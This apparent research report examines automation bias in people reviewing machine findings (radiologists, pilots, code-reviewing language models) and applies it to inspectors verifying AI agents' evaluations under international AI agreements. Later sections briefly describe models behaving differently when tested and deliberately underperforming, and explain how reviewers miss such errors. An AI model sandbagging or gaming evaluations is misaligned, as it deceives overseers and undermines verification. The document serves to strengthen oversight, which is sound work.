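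Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", or interrupting people to make them think before accepting a suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient should be replaced to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

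| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people had lost to wrong suggestions, but it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have led people to reject some good advice along with the bad.

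The three forms of interruption did not differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than waiting. Participants also found the interruptions more complex to use. The people who most liked and trusted the system tended to do worst when it was wrong, so inspectors' preferences are a poor basis for an inspectorate's choice of procedure.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether experts' assessments depend on when they see an AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own assessment first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

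When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed with it in 71% of assessments, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing it. The next table shows accuracy on the findings where experts were least likely to dispute the right answer.

| | Saw the AI immediately | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
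| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The threshold is very rough because, with so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. But the pattern is consistent with judging first making people less willing to take any advice, good or bad.

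The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's, equal to about 5% of the number that had conflicted with it. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), so they probably should have changed more. Judging first also had no clear effect when the AI flagged nothing. Radiologists then reported a finding 8% of the time if they had judged first and 7% if they had not.

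Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray, although individual times varied so much that a modest delay could have gone unnoticed. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in either case, but an inspector who had to reach a verdict from the transcripts before opening the agents' report would have far more extra work.

Berger and colleagues instead favour having the person and the AI judge independently and combining their answers with a rule, so that nobody receives advice. They found that this improved accuracy. An inspectorate would still need to decide what to do when an inspector and a machine reach opposite conclusions about a state.

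### Alerts when a radiologist and an AI disagree

A disagreement prompt lets reviewers judge first and interrupts them only if another reader disagrees. The largest test was PRAIM, a study in the German breast-screening programme, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The 119 radiologists chose whether to use viewing software with an AI for each mammogram. If a radiologist using the software judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

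At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women:

| What happened | Number of examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had judged it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their decision after 48% of the alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Women recalled after an accepted alert were much more likely to have cancer (38%) than women recalled in the group without AI (about 15%).

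After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate did not rise. The 204 cancers linked to the alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. However, the radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred a different viewer for suspicious cases. The adjustment may not have removed all the resulting bias.

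Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts. This claim is probably too strong, because two radiologists read each mammogram, and the one who did not see the alert may have flagged some of these cancers anyway. Sixty-one of the 204 cancers were non-invasive, and some of those might never have caused harm.

The alerts took little time overall. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Even if each of the 3,959 alerts added 69 seconds, the total would be about 76 extra hours for screening more than a quarter of a million women.

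The study did not establish how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer. Rejecting half of the alerts could have been good judgement or algorithm aversion, and only later diagnoses can show which.

PRAIM also tested a slightly different safeguard from the one an inspectorate needs, because its alerts used software to catch radiologists' mistakes, whereas automation bias can stop people from catching the software's. The software may even have encouraged that bias, because it labelled 59% of the mammograms "normal" before radiologists opened them. The radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may exploit automation bias to prevent needless recalls.

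### When both readers make the same mistake

No alert appears if the reviewer and the second reader both miss a problem. Let m be the share of real problems that the reviewer misses alone, s the share of those that the second reader flags, and q the share of correct alerts that the reviewer accepts. With the alerts,

share of problems missed = m × (1 − s × q)

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of problems and accepts 80% of a second reader's correct alerts. If the second reader flags 90% of the problems the reviewer missed, the share missed falls to 5.6%. If it flags only 45%, the share falls to 12.8%.

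The lower figure may be more realistic, since the AI used in the Swedish trial erred much more often on the cancers radiologists tended to miss. A second reader's value therefore depends on how well it does on the cases the reviewer gets wrong, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

A shared mistake can also make people more confident. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with two AIs. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), used-car buyers saw an AI's separate outputs from different types of data. Agreement between the outputs reassured them, even though the AI was right 75% of the time either way.

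Adding more machines does not necessarily solve automation bias. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from panels of three or five AIs and relied most heavily on unanimous panels. A single dissenting AI made them less likely to follow the majority, but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate. None of the three experiments tested experts reviewing findings in their own field, where they may be better at judging which source to believe.

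### Who settles a disagreement

When two readers disagree, whoever decides between them may discount the machine's reading. In the ScreenTrustCAD screening trial, an AI and two radiologists read mammograms from 54,991 women. A consensus discussion then determined which of the flagged women were recalled. The table combines figures from Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

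| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

About 1% of the women flagged only by the AI were diagnosed with cancer, twice the rate among women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet radiologists recalled a far smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI. Radiology Business interprets the lower recall rate as a sign of distrust in the AI.

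The figures do not prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of these women. If they recalled only the most obvious cases among the AI's flags, a large share of the women they recalled would have cancer even if nearly all the dismissed flags were false. Settling the question would require knowing how many of the dismissed flags were cancers.

In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly recalled. Of these women, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screening round.

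The arbitrators often had good reason to doubt the AI. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had not marked the right place. An arbitrator who looked where the AI had marked and saw healthy tissue would naturally reject the finding. In 24 other cases, the AI had marked the tumour and nothing else, so people are more likely to have discounted good evidence in those cases.

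Settling disagreements can also take a lot of work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but it also sent 861 more cases to the consensus conference and led to 149 more recalls. There were 86 extra discussions for each extra cancer found, compared with about 11 alerts for each cancer in PRAIM.

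Much of this difference probably comes from the threshold. The AI in the third-reader study flagged 8% of mammograms, and the safety net flagged 1.5%. The PRAIM alerts also went to one radiologist before anyone called a conference. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) used an arrangement between the two, with an AI as an additional reader. According to Lehnen and colleagues, a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and detection rose by 7%. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also concludes that an AI's effect on recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how people settle disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

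### A second person

Adding a second person does not always reduce errors. In an experiment by Skitka, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and having a partner did not reduce errors. One member of each pair tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems.

On average, the crews followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong directions and missed 1.85 of the six events it failed to announce. If partners had checked independently and either could have stopped an error, pairs would have followed about 1.8 wrong directions. The experiment was large enough to detect that improvement, but it may have been too small to detect a reduction of half an error.

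The partners may have distracted each other, or each may have relied on the other to check. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a monitoring task as they did alone.

NASA also ran a simulation with two-person crews of professional pilots, and automation bias remained a problem. None of those pilots flew alone, so the simulation cannot show whether having a partner reduced the bias.

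Two radiologists who read separately find many more cancers than one. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the average radiologist found 88 of the 115 known cancers, and pairs found 105. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have found about 109. The 115 known cancers exclude any that both radiologists and the AI missed, so the true detection rates were probably lower.

The radiologists recorded their own verdicts before comparing them and did not see the AI's results during their first reading. The students shared a screen and an automated aid, and only one of them could act. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that independence explains the results, but it plausibly does. An inspectorate that pays for a second inspector should therefore have both record a verdict before they talk, rather than have one countersign the other's report.

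### A second machine

A second AI would be cheaper than a second inspector, but it could accept the first machine's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models that looked for security flaws in code using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The test used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one.

Some of the notes contained planted errors, which were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could test either kind of claim against the code they were given.

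False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, apparently because an alarm prompted them to look for the check, which they then found. People in the letter-search experiments also caught more false alarms than misses.

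Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points in one sample but failed on new code. Liu and Gao had more success when they checked each claim in a separate request to the model and then showed it which claims had turned out to be false. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false and did not lower it when they were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

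The experiment used short pieces of code, and checking each claim in a long report would require many more requests. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI is a weak second reader if it reads another AI's conclusions before checking them. To get an independent reading, an inspectorate would have to give the second AI the evidence without the first one's verdict. Even then, the two could make the same mistakes, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways.

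### Warnings, training and questions

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three ways of preparing students for the aid's errors. One group was told they could check its directions against the instruments, and another was told they had to. The third was also told they had to check, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Preparation | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
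|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

Teaching students about automation bias significantly reduced commission errors. Ordering them to check did not, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every direction. None of the measures significantly reduced omission errors, possibly because trained students are reminded to check when the aid gives a direction, but not when it fails to announce an event.

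Skitka counted only these two kinds of error, so we don't know whether the trained students also rejected more of the aid's correct directions. Even after training, they followed 43% of its wrong directions.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested simpler warnings on people who classified images of fictitious tissue samples. In their first experiment, people were less likely to follow wrong advice if they read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake when they later worked without the AI.

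In a third experiment, some people worked without the AI from the start. They made fewer errors than people who had the AI, even those who had been warned. This AI repeatedly made the same type of mistake in a task that people could do well alone, so the result does not mean that warned reviewers usually do worse with a machine.

Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between false positives and false negatives. In their task, people looked at the same sample to check either verdict, so neither check took more work. This may explain the apparent conflict with the letter-search experiments. Misses may therefore be especially hard to catch only when checking for them takes more searching than checking a reported finding.

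Another approach is to ask reviewers questions that challenge the machine's finding, such as what evidence would count against it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which would question the reviewer, and "defeaters", which would present reasons to doubt a recommendation, but they don't test either. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflective questions seemed to make people think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Reviewers who are asked the same question every time could also learn to answer it by rote.

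### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability means that people expect to justify their work to someone else. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports an early series of experiments in which people who felt accountable showed less automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then varied what people were accountable for. People made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

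*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that accountability also helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students. The students used an automated decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes in identifying targets, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

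Accountability did not work as well with professional pilots. In the simulator study that included the false engine fire, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did check more and make fewer errors. But this finding came only from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

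The pilots may also have felt responsible already, since pilots are expected to. If so, another reminder would have added little, and the same might be true of inspectors.

The effect of accountability also depends on which decisions inspectors have to justify. If they have to justify rejecting a report but not signing one, they have a reason to sign, much as the extra typing gave people a reason to accept in the experiment on emissions tables. Holding inspectors responsible only for missed breaches could have the opposite effect, because the safest choice would then be to reject anything doubtful. An inspectorate could instead require a short written account of the evidence for either decision, although this would take time on every report.

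### Ranking the remedies by evidence from experts

This ranking reflects how well researchers have tested each remedy on experts, not how well it works. Accountability ranks above warnings, for example, because researchers compared accountable pilots with others, although they found no significant benefit.

| Remedy | Evidence from experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reading, with an alert or discussion when readers disagree | Large studies of radiologists in real screening programmes | Found problems that the first reader had missed |
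| Judging before seeing the machine's verdict | 19 veterinary radiologists | Slightly less agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong |
| Accountability imposed from outside | Professional pilots in a simulator | No significant effect |
| A partner who sees the same machine output | Pilots in two-person crews, with none flying alone for comparison | Automation bias persisted |
| Warnings, training about automation bias, and questions | Little direct evidence; the doctors in Pakistan all took the same course | Some benefit for students and other non-experts |
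| A second machine that reviews the first | No test of whether it helps human experts | Language models accepted false assurances |

Independent second reading is the best-supported remedy, but the screening studies mostly measured whether an extra reader could find cancers that people had missed. They did not test whether a second radiologist caught more deliberately planted AI errors, which would be a more direct test of automation bias. The planted errors would need to include missed problems as well as false alarms.

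## What this predicts for inspectors checking automated evaluations of AI models

An inspectorate could test this most directly by giving inspectors automated evaluations with planted errors and counting how many errors they catch. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or any other on people who check AI evaluation reports. The closest work is probably *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which people judged the output of an AI that was usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, people could research GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. *Confirmation bias* concludes that it is hard to give people meaningful help with such judgments. However, the participants were checking answers to questions, not assessments of what a model can do.

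Any predictions about inspectors therefore rest on analogy with pilots, radiologists and the other people in these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so the analogy could sometimes fail.

### Who has proposed inspections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways for countries to check evaluations of each other's models. The simplest is for international inspectors to watch the developer's researchers run the tests. Scher and Thiergart think countries could arrange this within a year. A verifier could also repeat some of the tests to see whether the results match.

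A more ambitious option is an "evaluations bot", an AI system that rival states would build together and trust. Thorough testing can require direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and few states would give that access to people working for a foreign government. The bot could run the tests and reveal only a result that gives away no secrets.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that states declare how they use large numbers of AI chips, including which models they train. A verifier would then check that the declarations are true and complete, and that the declared models follow the rules. It could use fixed tests, or let humans or AI agents test a model step by step. Baker and colleagues warn that human testers make it harder to keep secrets. If states take that concern seriously, AI agents will probably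 run the tests and people will mostly see the results.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list human inspectors among the possible verification methods, but also ask whether digital verification needs humans in the loop. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) give people a much larger role. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and logs. They might also direct AI agents to search these records and flag possible violations for review. The inspectors would then be checking machine findings about a company rather than a model, but the weakness would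 be the same, because nobody would routinely read the records that the agents did not flag.

The inspectors might not be neutral. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 verification arrangements from 31 arms-control agreements. In 58 of the 61 arrangements from two-country agreements, the countries inspected each other. Nearly half of the arrangements from agreements among more countries used an international body. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI labs and treat an international inspectorate as a long-term goal.

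No such inspectorate appears to exist yet. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a step towards an international body in July, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September that China and the US would create an AI incident channel. Neither is the same as a team with the right to examine models. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues still wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would need more research and testing.

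### What an inspector would receive

A full report would probably contain a verdict, scores on each test, the agents' written reasons and the transcripts, which record what the model was asked and what it did. A state worried about secrets might agree to share much less. Baker and colleagues suggest that a confidential test could output only "pass" or "fail", so that the verifier cannot use the test to extract information about the model.

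| What the inspector has | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|
| "Pass" or "fail" | Whether the approved program produced the result |
| Scores | Whether the verdict follows from the scores, and whether they fit earlier results |
| Written reasons | Whether the argument is consistent |
| Transcripts | Whether the agents graded the answers correctly and the tests ran properly |
| Permission to run more tests | Whether a different method reveals an ability that the agents did not find |

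With only the first row, a human signature would add almost nothing. The result might carry a digital signature proving that the agreed program produced it on approved hardware, but that signature can be valid even if the test is badly designed. Some inspectors could easily take the digital signature as a sign that the conclusion is right.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined attacker could break current versions. States may therefore have to choose between a confidential test that inspectors cannot examine and an open one that exposes more of the model.

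### How an automated evaluation can be wrong

Bad grading is common even in well-known tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On three of them, the physicists audited 152 cases that automatic graders had counted as failures and found that the model had made an error in only four. In the others, the grader had rejected a right answer, or the question or official solution was defective. One grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the official solution was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

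The corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, from 47% to 79%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second covers only the 116 questions that remained of the original 202.

Such errors make a model look less capable than it is, so in a test of a dangerous ability they would make it look safer than it is. There may also be wrong answers that were marked correct, but Ansari and colleagues had little chance of finding them. On four of the six benchmarks, they audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong.

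Experts who write the questions make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. It compared numerical answers with the experts' own solutions, partly to avoid errors an AI grader might make. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems it had solved, but the experts rechecked their solutions and found subtle mistakes in them. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that left a convention unclear.

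The experts found their mistakes because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had made the same mistakes, its answers would have matched the official ones and probably nobody would have checked.

Careful screening by people does not remove all the flaws either. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Many of the tests rejected working programs. One test required a function name that did not appear in the problem.

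This benchmark also had errors that raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory, so these must have been in its training data. A state could in principle face a false accusation if its model had memorised the answers to a test of some dangerous skill without having the skill.

Having people regrade the answers may not show whether the automatic grades are right. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people graded 60 test cases without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the cases. One agreed with the software on 63%, which is no better than chance given how often that person and the software each said "pass". Judging by these figures, that person passed 18 of the 20 cases that the software had failed. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the software mainly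 checked the structure of the output, while the people judged its content.

A model can also score badly because evaluators did too little to draw out its ability. Scher and Thiergart mention a lack of resources, limited access to the model and undiscovered techniques as possible causes. This happened by accident in the physics experiment, where Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer to one problem because it repeatedly hit an output length limit, but solved the same problem in another round. MIRI, the American non-profit where Scher and Thiergart work, wrote in its *Summary* of their paper that, as of 2026, AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

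Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whether by itself or because its developer has arranged it.

| Source of error | Usual effect | Would the transcripts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects right answers | The model looks less capable | Yes, if the inspector recognises a right answer |
| A question or official solution is wrong | The model usually looks less capable | Only to someone who can solve the problem |
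| The model memorised the answers | The model looks more capable | Sometimes |
| The agents did not draw out the ability | The model looks less capable | They may show a technical fault, but not a method nobody tried |
| The model behaves differently in tests | The model usually looks less capable | Not reliably |

Most of these errors would cause misses rather than false alarms. They can also spread from one agent to the next. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. If one agent grades the answers and another writes the report, the second may repeat the first one's mistake more convincingly.

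### How the inspector's task compares with those in the experiments

| | Pilots with a false fire warning | Radiologists in breast screening | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common are real problems? | Rare | Under 1% of women | Unknown, perhaps rare |
| What does a check involve? | Looking at a few indicators | Examining a few images | Reading many transcripts or repeating tests |
| When do missed problems come to light? | Usually soon | Often within two years | Perhaps never |
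| How much time is there? | Very little | Often a minute or two | Days |
| Might someone want the reviewer to be wrong? | No | No | Yes |

Inspectors' one clear advantage is time. An inspector with a week to review a report doesn't have to react as quickly as a pilot who thinks an engine is on fire. But a week is short if the report rests on thousands of pages of transcripts, and the medical students who followed bad prescribing advice did so even when they worked without interruptions.

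Lack of feedback may be a worse problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could sometimes tell that a state was using a much more capable model than the one inspectors had tested, but that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be difficult to detect. An inspector who wrongly cleared a model capable of dangerous cyberattacks might therefore never discover the mistake, and would continue to think the agents' reports were reliable.

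The agents' past accuracy is a poor guide because the inspected state has an interest in the result. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to hide a violation would choose the part of the system where it was least likely to get caught. If inspectors had stopped reading transcripts, that part could be the evaluation itself. Keeping the test questions secret would make cheating harder, but it would also make it harder for the state to point out a flawed question.

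### Wrong clearances will pass more often than wrong accusations

An inspector will probably accept a larger share of wrong "within limits" reports than of wrong reports of a breach. Confidence in this prediction should be high because the letter searchers, the document specialists at Sandia and the language models that reviewed code all handled false alarms better than misses.

The main reason is that clearances take more work to check. A clearance is a claim about everything the model did and everything it could have done with better prompts or tools. Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proving a negative claim among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

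Politics should widen the gap, because a falsely accused state will protest and hire experts to find the mistake, whereas no state will appeal a false clearance of its own model. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for ambiguous signs of a violation, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. These steps would test only accusations, since a wrong clearance would never trigger them.

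The prediction could fail if both kinds of check took the same effort, as they did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. An inspectorate might bring the effort closer to equal by testing a few abilities thoroughly instead of hundreds superficially.

### Scrutiny will fall as the agents improve

Inspectors will probably catch a smaller share of the agents' errors as those errors become rarer. Confidence in this prediction should be moderate to high, because the evidence for some decline is fairly good. The letter-search experiments gave mixed results, but people miss more targets in ordinary searches when targets are rare, and they monitor a machine less well when its performance never varies.

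Inspectors have another reason to defer when the agents are very capable. In the physics experiment, experts and Astra disagreed on several problems, and the experts turned out to be wrong on nearly all of them. An inspector who knows of such cases and finds an apparent mistake in the agents' grading may reasonably suspect their own reasoning first. They would usually be right to do so, but they would occasionally drop a correct objection, especially on a subject they knew less well than the agents did.

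Less scrutiny might not lead to more undetected breaches, because the agents would also miss fewer of them. But it would help a state that had found a way to cause an error on purpose.

### Fluent reports will persuade

A well-written report will probably make inspectors more likely to accept a wrong verdict when they cannot easily check its claims. This prediction deserves moderate confidence, and less if inspectors can read the transcripts and the report says exactly where to look. The small study of specialists at Sandia suggests that an explanation can make a wrong label more convincing, although it did not isolate the explanation's effect. Liu and Gao cite work in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. A clear 40-page summary could give an inspector the same false sense of having understood the tests.

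Some evidence goes against this prediction. Radiologists benefited from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning when they could compare it with the scan, though that version of GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which analysed 4,551 judgments by AI reviewers on compliance tasks, found that elaborate accounts of how someone had done the work did not make the reviewers miss errors. Instead, some reviewers confidently rejected correct work.

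In those tasks, the reviewers could always see the evidence against a verdict, which is when explanations should do the least harm. The reviewers were also language models, not people. Still, the result is a reason for caution for any inspectorate that plans to use AI to check the agents' reports, because more detailed reports might produce more false alarms instead of more reliable verdicts.

### Political stakes may lead inspectors to reject correct accusations

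An inspector who finds a breach may set off sanctions or a diplomatic crisis, while one who asks for another round of tests risks much less. Some inspectors may therefore reject correct accusations or demand an unreasonable amount of proof. This is a low-confidence prediction because it rests mostly on the survey of Israeli soldiers, who were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from an AI.

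Research has not settled whether people treat machines more harshly than humans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises two conflicting results. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Madhavan and Wiegmann reported that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

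The direction of the bias probably depends on who employs the inspector. An official of an international body may fear offending a powerful member state and look for reasons to doubt the agents. An inspector from a rival state may be eager to believe an accusation and suspicious of every clearance. If bilateral AI agreements follow the usual pattern in arms control, most inspectors will come from rival states, and the main problem could be that they accept wrong accusations too readily.

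More detail removed the soldiers' reluctance, so a breach report with precise references to the transcripts might also persuade an inspector who doubts the machine. It would have less effect on one who believes the report but does not want to be responsible for the consequences.

### An example with 1,000 results

This invented example shows where breaches could be missed. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results on declared models, and 20 of those results are for models over the agreed limit. The agents flag 18 of the 20 and miss two. They also wrongly flag 49 of the 980 results for models within the limit.

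| | Agents flag it | Agents clear it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Within the limit | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 27% of the flags are real, so an inspector should not accuse a state based on one flag. Suppose the inspectorate repeats each flagged test, and the second test also flags 90% of real breaches and 5% of sound results. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, about 87% of the results flagged twice are real breaches. The figure would be lower if the same faulty question caused errors in both tests.

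Whether an 87% probability of a breach is enough to justify an accusation depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. An inspector who considers a false accusation as harmful as a missed breach should accuse at any probability above 50%. One who considers it nine times as harmful needs more than 90% and would reasonably ask for further evidence, so a refusal to accuse is not necessarily algorithm aversion.

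The flags deserve as much attention as the clearances, because they contain 18 of the 20 breaches. If inspectors wrongly dismiss two of those 18, the number missed rises from two to four. So even if inspectors judge flags much better than clearances, as the first prediction implies, they could still miss as many breaches among the flags as among the clearances.

The two breaches among the 933 clearances are much harder to find. Rechecking a random 10%, or 93 reports, has only about a 19% chance of including either of them:

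1 − (840/933) × (839/932) ≈ 0.19

The inspector must also recognise the breach. For the last column of the next table, we assume that inspectors recognise 60% of the missed breaches they recheck.

| Clearances rechecked | Chance of including at least one missed breach | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 93 (10%) | 19% | 12% |
| 280 (30%) | 51% | 33% |
| 467 (50%) | 75% | 51% |
| 933 (100%) | 100% | 84% |

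If each recheck took two working days, the 10% sample would take one person 186 working days, and a full recheck would take more than eight years. An inspectorate could save time by rechecking the results closest to the limit, which should include many ordinary grading errors. But a model that deliberately did badly might score far below the limit, so part of the sample should remain random. Random sampling is also a deterrent, because a state cannot know which of its clearances inspectors will reopen.

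### Measuring inspectors with planted errors

The 60% in the example is a guess, which an inspectorate could replace with a measurement. It could take old evaluations in which experts confirmed a breach, have the agents write reports that wrongly clear the models, and mix these reports into inspectors' normal work. The agents' reasons and references would have to fit the wrong verdict, unlike the highlighting in the Sandia study.

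Suppose that inspectors catch 24 of 40 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%, so they may miss anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of wrong clearances. If they caught the same proportion in a test four times as large, 96 of 160, the interval would narrow to about 52% to 67%.

Forty cases are also too few for most comparisons. If a second group caught 30 out of 40 after a training course, the difference between its 75% and the first group's 60% could easily be due to chance. If eight inspectors each reviewed five of the 40 cases, the interval would probably understate the uncertainty, because one or two inspectors might account for most of the errors.

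The catch rate has to come with a count of the correct reports that inspectors reject. In the example, inspectors who catch 60% of wrong clearances but also reject 30% of right ones would order about 279 unnecessary re-tests to find, on average, 1.2 breaches. An inspectorate might accept that many re-tests for a very dangerous ability, but it should know how many to expect. The test should also include planted false accusations, or the inspectors will soon learn that all the planted errors are clearances.

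Another group of inspectors should judge the same 40 transcripts without seeing the agents' verdict. If they recognise the breach in 32 of them, then about eight of the first group's 16 errors would probably have occurred anyway, and the agents' verdict accounts for the other eight. Better training in the subject might reduce the errors that would have occurred anyway, and having inspectors judge each transcript before they see the verdict might reduce the rest.

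Tests with planted errors will probably overstate how well inspectors catch real ones. Adding 40 wrong clearances to the 933 in the example would make wrong clearances about 20 times as common, and people find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is more common. The inspectors may also know they are being tested. However, planting errors all year round might keep inspectors more alert.

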